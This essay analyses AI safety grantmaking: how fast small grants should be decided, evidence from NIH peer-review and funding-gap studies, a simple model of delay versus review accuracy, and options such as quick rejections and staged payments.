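Consistent reviewers can all miss the same problem, though. Alexander's biologists recommended a project because its science was sound. A friend who invested in start-ups asked why the team needed money when a well-known incubator had already funded it. An impressive executive had also disappeared from the project's recent reports. The friend suspected that something had gone wrong and the incubator had lost confidence. The biologists hadn't thought to ask about any of this, although it didn't prove that the project was bad.

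Good references could mislead as well. Alexander was impressed that George Church, a famous Harvard biologist, advised one applicant, until he found that Church advised several others too. One evaluator, who worked for Church, explained that Church was bad at saying no. A reviewer with only 15 minutes would probably have counted Church's name as strong evidence.

Rushed review also hurts good applicants. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, Alexander said he had turned down some projects because he couldn't find anyone qualified to judge them. He had the same problem in a later round, which funded 42 of 654 applications, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). BlueDot's job is easier because it covers only two fields and most of its grants are much smaller.

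### What happened to the projects

The public evidence on Rapid Grants is mainly the number of grants and their total value. In early 2026, BlueDot's staff said that they thought the programme had worked, and that some of its best grants had gone to projects other than technical research. BlueDot doesn't appear to have published how many grantees finished their projects, founded organisations or failed, although its completion reports should contain much of this information. Even a summary of 100 randomly chosen reports would be useful.

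ACX Grants has published more about its results, and some of them are hard to interpret. Alexander gave $10,000 to a campaign for approval voting in Seattle, a system that lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reports that the proposal failed, but a rival reform that opponents had put forward to distract from it unexpectedly passed. Alexander couldn't tell whether Seattle's new voting system would be better than the old one or whether to call the grant a success.

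Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores* reviews another set of small projects that investors had backed after reading their proposals. The judge thought three forecasting projects accounted for almost all the value. One had looked very promising to him from the start, but he had doubted that the second team would ever finish its product, and the third had looked like a scam or an overambitious plan. He also doubted that the investors, including himself, had been good at picking winners.

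This is one person's opinion of one round, but if a few projects produce most of the value, a high completion rate wouldn't show that a scheme works well. BlueDot would also need to know how good its best projects were and whether they would have happened without a grant. More time reading the proposals might not have changed the same judge's mind, so his mistakes are a reason to give small sums to odd applicants quickly.

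### Whether such small sums can start an organisation

A commenter on Brooks's announcement, who volunteered in AI safety alongside a full-time job, said $5,000 would make little difference to him. He wanted several funders to promise enough money for him to quit his job, to be paid only if he did. Brooks told him to request the smallest amount that would let him leave, such as $30,000 for six months, so that the funder would have to give at least that much or nothing. Makiievskyi added that there seemed to be plenty of money and too few great applicants.

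Brooks's advice works if the amount needed is below the scheme's maximum. Our founders' project would cost $20,000 a month. They couldn't start an organisation on a Rapid Grant, because the largest would last one month and the average one about five days.

A small grant could still help them get a larger one. They could use $3,200 to rent computing power, build a first version of their tool in the evenings, and show the results when applying for a Seed Grant. Lyptus Research grew in a similar way, although its first grant was $32,000.

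Few people can have gone from a BlueDot Rapid Grant to a Seed Grant so far. Even if every Seed Grant had gone to a project that began with a Rapid Grant, only about 1.4% of Rapid Grants would have led to one. Other funders may have supported some of the rest, and many Rapid Grants pay for things like travel or a meetup, which were never meant to become organisations.

If our founders already have a working prototype, they should apply for the Seed Grant straight away, because BlueDot would probably answer before they could finish a second prototype.

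## What delay costs and what review catches

A funder who decides faster gives up some review, which is worthwhile only if the delay would lose more value than the review would save. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this tradeoff.

### A model of the choice

Suppose a grant costs 100. Half of all projects are good and produce 300, and the other half produce nothing. A funder who says yes to everyone at once gains, on average per application,

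½ × 300 − 100 = 50

Now suppose the funder takes three months to review each application. The review stops 60% of the bad projects and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. Out of every 100 applications, the funder pays for 45 good projects and 20 bad ones, so it spends an average of 65 per application. Meanwhile the delay destroys a share L of each good project's value, because founders leave or the work comes too late. The gain is now

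0.45 × 300 × (1 − L) − 65 = 70 − 135L

If delay caused no loss, the review would add 20 per application. Review remains better than instant approval until L reaches 20/135, or about 15%.

The threshold is higher if bad projects do damage. If each bad project causes harm worth 100, funding every project gains nothing on average, while review yields 50 − 135L. Review is then worth the wait unless delay destroys more than about 37% of a good project's value.

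The result also depends on the review's accuracy. Rejecting a bad but harmless project saves 100, while rejecting a good one loses 200. A review that rejected 40% of bad projects and 20% of good ones would therefore add no net value, even if it took no time.

Two of the model's assumptions favour speed. One is that the funder has enough money for all its applicants. If it doesn't, it can give whatever it saves on bad projects to other applicants, and comparing value per dollar spent raises the first threshold from 15% to about 28%. The other assumption is that half the applicants are good. If fewer than a third were, funding everyone would cost more than it was worth, so the model fits applications that have already passed a basic screen.

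### Why small grants justify less review

Reviewers' time costs roughly the same whether the applicant wants $3,000 or $100,000. Suppose a full review takes $2,000 of staff time and the delay reduces a good project's value by 5%. Before staff costs, the review is then worth about 13% of the grant. For our two founders, who want $120,000, that is $15,900, well above the cost of the review. For an average BlueDot Rapid Grant of $3,200, it is $424, so the review would lose almost $1,600. The review breaks even at a grant of about $15,000.

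A realistic price for reviewing a grant of our founders' size is $2,000. *Lightcone Commons* pays its evaluators 2% of what they recommend, or $2,400 on $120,000. For a Rapid Grant, 2% is $64, which might pay for an hour of someone's time.

At some funders, reviewing a small application delays larger grants, so the reviewer's pay understates the cost. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do AI safety grantmaking. For a funder as short of staff as Coefficient Giving, the model would also have to include that delay.

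### What late money does to scientists

The best evidence on delay comes from American biomedical labs. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied the R01, the NIH's main grant for independent researchers. An R01 lasts four or five years, after which the lab has to apply for a renewal. Even when the NIH approves the renewal, the new money sometimes arrives after the old has run out. Over 20% of the grants renewed between 2005 and 2018 had a gap of more than 30 days.

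Tham and colleagues linked university records to tax data and compared people in labs that had a funding gap with people in labs that didn't. All the labs had won their renewals, so the results mostly reflect late money rather than weak research. The two groups had followed similar paths before the grants expired.

In labs with only one R01, a funding gap raised the share of people with no job in the US by 3 percentage points, an increase of about 40%, and the effect lasted at least five years. The increase was 6.1 points among graduate students and postdocs, and there was no sign of one among faculty. About half of those who dropped out of US employment seem to have left the country. Those who kept working in the US earned 20% less than their peers in labs without a gap.

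In labs with several R01s, a gap had no effect on jobs or earnings. A second grant apparently let the lab keep paying people until the first one resumed. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than gaps of 30 to 90 days. If the same is true elsewhere, cutting a gap from four months to two would help less than making sure the grantee has other money. One lab head described a technician who had started another job by the time the grant came through.

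These figures don't give L directly, because they measure careers and not the value of lost research. But if a gap gave each of two founders an extra 6% chance of leaving, there would be about a 12% chance of losing at least one. For a project that needs both, that alone would nearly reach the 15% threshold.

The closest match in AI safety is a small organisation waiting for its only funder to renew a grant. Its staff are often on short contracts, like postdocs, and it has no other money to pay them. Our founders, by contrast, still have their jobs, so if an answer comes late they lose time and perhaps enthusiasm, but not income.

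### Founders who stopped waiting

For AI safety itself, there are only personal accounts of the effects of delay. In the forum post *Uncommon career advice*, the founder of AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, says the organisation ran out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. The founder had at some point given up without noticing, and even if the grant had arrived, would not have wanted to run the project by the time it next needed funding.

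A few days after announcing the closure, the founder learned that the fund had held back because it was short of money. The founder had also been talking to a donor who could have paid for a whole year. That donor hesitated because the fund still hadn't decided, and assumed the fund knew of some problem.

Other people then got in touch with similar stories. Some had received several grants but had such bad experiences as applicants that they stopped applying and left their work or the field. People with complaints are more likely to write to someone who has just complained in public, so we can't tell from these stories how common such cases are. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI safety founders take other jobs while they wait. A funder could find out by asking everyone who withdraws why they did, and by checking a year later what rejected applicants are doing.

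In Fast Grants' survey, 64% of respondents said their work would not have happened without the grant. They were describing the effect of having the money, whenever it came, so the survey doesn't show the effect of delay.

The founder thought getting an answer later than expected did more harm than a long wait. They wrote that expecting an answer in 30 days and getting it in 35 is worse than expecting it in 90 and getting it in 85. They wanted funders to set a decision date that was "embarrassingly achievable", and said that as an applicant they would now set their own date and withdraw if it passed without an answer. Someone on the fund's side replied that many of its most valuable grants needed a very quick answer, and that some applications take far longer to judge than others. A funder could address both concerns by promising a latest date and answering earlier when it can, which would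 make L smaller for the same wait.

### How far reviewers agree

Longer review helps only if reviewers can tell good projects from bad ones, and reviewers who disagree about the same application can't all be right. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the NIH's process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications and found no agreement about quality. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who read it than on the research it proposed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* partly explains why. Each reviewer was consistent, but one might give a good score to an application with several weaknesses while another gave a bad score to an application with just as many.

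Discussing applications in meetings didn't make different panels agree. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Panel members had persuaded one another, and a different panel would have favored different applications. Consensus among an AI safety fund's evaluators therefore isn't necessarily a sign of accuracy.

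However, the reviewers in this experiment had an unusually hard task, because they were trying to tell excellent applications from good ones. The NIH had eventually funded every proposal, some immediately and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* points out that several other findings of low agreement also came from studies of top applications only, and that groups of reviewers did better across the full range. But a larger experiment with 412 scientists still found low agreement, even though half of its 48 applications had failed to win funding.

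The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), started from 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Differences between applications explained only 18 to 29% of the variation in individual scores, and the rest came from the reviewers and from chance. A funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach the usual standard for good reliability, 75%.

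In the same study, reviewers who had to study an application in depth disagreed with one another only about 6% less than ordinary panel members did. Outside specialists disagreed about 15% more, perhaps because they noticed different things. These results don't show who was right, but they give little reason to think that another month with the same reader would change much. Adding readers probably helps more. If one review has a reliability of 0.20, the average of three has a reliability of 0.43 and the average of five has 0.56.

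Reviewers may agree more easily on rejections than on approvals. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33 to 35% of the best ones. Part of this difference would arise by chance, so the figures are weaker evidence for quick rejections than they seem. If every reviewer rejected 80% of applications at random, a second reviewer would agree with 80% of the first one's rejections but only 20% of the first one's approvals.

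### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers could disagree a lot and still be right on average. An analysis of more than 130,000 NIH R01 grants from 1980 to 2008 found that better review scores were associated with better results. Among applicants with similar records, a score ten percentile points worse was associated with about 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Among these grants, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17%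 produced no citations.

These findings are compatible. A 15% difference in citations matters to an agency that makes thousands of grants, even though individual projects vary so much that a score is a poor predictor of how any one of them will do. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could pick out the top 20% of applications and fund some of those at random. An AI safety fund could learn from this without holding a lottery. If it has ten good applications and money for five, it probably shouldn't spend a month ranking them precisely.

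Neither analysis can show whether review stops 60% of bad projects, because both left out the applications that the NIH rejected. A funder could measure that only by funding some of the projects its reviewers disliked.

The results apply only partly to AI safety. R01 applicants are usually established scientists who have written long, careful proposals. Applications to an open AI safety fund range from excellent to careless, so the weakest ones should be easier to recognise. Reviewers may agree even less than biologists do about the best ones, because people in the field disagree about which research is useful and can't settle the matter by counting citations. Studies of scores also don't measure the value of other parts of a good investigation, such as calling a referee, who might reveal that a founder has already accepted another job.

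### Do AI safety funders use the wrong methods?

A former leader of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that closed in 2025 for lack of money, thinks AI safety funders judge applications badly because they never learned how traditional foundations do it. He looked up the AI safety staff of five large funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation.

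He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services. The judges used a written scoring sheet, with up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Applicants could see the sheet in advance and everyone's scores afterwards. When Open Philanthropy turned down his advocacy group, it praised the group's policy ideas and doubted its political skills, but gave no scores and didn't explain what would have been good enough. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers gave each application a number from −5 to +5, but they had no written criteria for choosing it.

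The critic has an obvious interest, since these funders rejected his group, but the replies he got were not very convincing. One fund manager doubted that any functional fund had formalised criteria, although the NIH has had them for years. Another grantmaker worried that applicants would tailor their work to the criteria, for example by holding pointless meetings with congressional staff if meetings earned points. The critic answered that a funder can also score the quality of the meetings, and that grantmakers should be free to overrule the total score if they write down why.

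The peer review studies are a problem for his argument. The NIH's reviewers all had the same instructions and still disagreed, and Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria to bring only small improvements. Apartments are also much easier to count than reductions in the risk from AI. Written criteria would probably improve speed more than accuracy. Our founders could check in an hour whether their plan was likely to qualify, and a reviewer could reject a hopeless application by pointing to the criterion it failed. A funder could test the effect on accuracy by having two people score 50 old applications with a rubric and two others score them without one.

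*What's wrong with grantmaking* makes a different complaint. When a funder only evaluates proposals, applicants must both think of a good project and be the right people to run it, and those with only one of these strengths are rejected. If a reviewer likes our founders but not their tool, suggesting a better project could turn a wrong rejection into a useful grant. This would take more of the reviewer's time, so it suits large grants better than small ones.

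### If there is little time left

People who expect powerful AI soon have another reason to hurry. When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, it argued that organisations need small early grants before they can use large ones. It cited a forecast by Ransohoff that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether the field grows big enough in time. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that newcomers need time to learn and that organisations may need years to earn the trust of policymakers and AI companies. It also asks whether more money will even be useful by 2028.

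If a project produces its value evenly over a window of T months, starting three months late loses 3/T of that value.

| Window in which the work is useful | Loss from a three-month delay |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 25% |
| 18 months | 17% |
| 5 years | 5% |
| 20 years | About 1% |

Even if Ransohoff's 12 to 18 months is the whole window, the losses from a three-month review are above the 15% threshold for harmless projects and below the 37% threshold for harmful ones. So a short window is a reason to skip the review for a training course or a testing tool, but a much weaker reason to skip it for a project that could backfire.

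With a longer window, lateness alone doesn't justify skipping the review, and the risk of losing people matters more. If the work is useful for five years and there is a 10% chance that the founders give up during the review, L is about 14.5%, just under the threshold.

Funders can plan for more than one AI timeline. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that one of its teams plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. It could likewise review some grants quickly and others slowly, depending on when the work is needed.

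The main reply to the argument from short timelines is that funders who rush can fund the wrong projects. Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable, and a careless advocacy group can damage trust that others spent years earning. Both mistakes are harder to correct when time is short.

But in this model, a slow general review may be a poor defence against serious harm. Suppose each bad project is worth −300, as harmful as a good project is beneficial. Funding every applicant would then lose 100 per application. The three-month review would yield 10 − 135L, so if delay destroyed more than about 7% of a good project's value, the funder would do better to make no grants of this kind. It needs a check that catches more of the harmful projects, and this need not take longer. Asking two well-informed people specifically about harm might take a few days, and a check like this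 also limits the unilateralist's curse.

Slow decisions can also lead people to help AI companies build more capable systems. The founder of AI Safety Support thought that some people who left after bad experiences with funders might have gone on to do so.

### Ways to get some of both

A funder can reject the obviously weak applications within a week and approve the rest. Suppose this quick screen stops only 30% of bad projects, half as many as the full review, and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones. It yields 63, compared with 70 for a full review with no loss from delay. If the delay destroys more than about 5% of a good project's value, the quick screen yields more. It also frees rejected applicants to look for funding elsewhere and leaves reviewers fewer applications to read.

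Staged payment means paying part of the grant at once, finishing the review while the project runs, and paying the rest only if it passes. If the first payment prevents all the losses from delay, and the funder pays a share *a* at the start, the yield is

70 − 35*a*

Staging works better when the review is short compared with the project. Our founders would spend $60,000, half their grant, in the first three months, so staging would yield about 53, hardly better than paying everything at once. For a two-year project, the first three months are only an eighth of the cost, and staging would yield about 66. The table compares the options for harmless projects, leaving out reviewers' time.

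| Rule | Delay would destroy 5% | Delay would destroy 15% | Delay would destroy 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say yes to everyone at once | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Review for three months, then pay | 63 | 50 | 36 |
| Quick no within a week, yes to the rest | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Pay an eighth at once, the rest after review | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Pay half at once, the rest after review | 53 | 53 | 53 |

The figures for staged payment are optimistic, because few people will resign from a job for half a grant. The founder of AI Safety Support thinks funders should pay in full or say no. A funder that gives too little "to see how it goes" may later blame the project for not achieving results that the funder never paid for. The founder knew someone whose grant was not renewed after a year, and compared this to being fired by a manager they had never met. A funder could avoid some of these problems by agreeing with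 grantees at the start on what they must show, who will judge it and when.

On the other hand, by the second review at three months, our founders should have a rough version of their tool. A specialist could learn more from spending an afternoon with it than from spending another month with the proposal.

Funders can extend the same idea over several grants by raising a grantee's cap as their record improves. Suppose 80% of applicants with a successful first grant have a good second project. Approving all of them immediately yields 140. The same three-month review would yield 136 even if the delay did no harm, because there are few bad projects left to stop and many good ones to reject by mistake. In practice, a reviewer who knows the grantee should make fewer such mistakes. Still, funders could reasonably give proven grantees more money with less checking, up to a limit, and save full reviews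 for newcomers who want large sums and for projects that could do harm.

Review after payment can only improve later decisions, either by changing how much a grantmaker may give, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its speculators, or by teaching people what to look for. If a grantmaker learned enough to raise the share of good projects from 50% to 60%, an instant yes would yield 80, more than the three-month review could yield even if it took no time. But learning takes years when the value of the work is slow to appear, and it requires funders to check how past grants turned out.

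For renewals, a small reserve might be worth more than any of this. Tham and colleagues found damage only in labs without a second R01, so a funder that can't decide before the old grant ends could pay two or three months of salaries while it decides. One Lightspeed applicant, who got an answer within a week but was still waiting for the money two months later, wanted someone to offer quick bridge loans. A loan works well for someone with an approved grant, since the grant will repay it. Someone still waiting on a decision could end up with a debt and no project, so in that case the money should be a gift.
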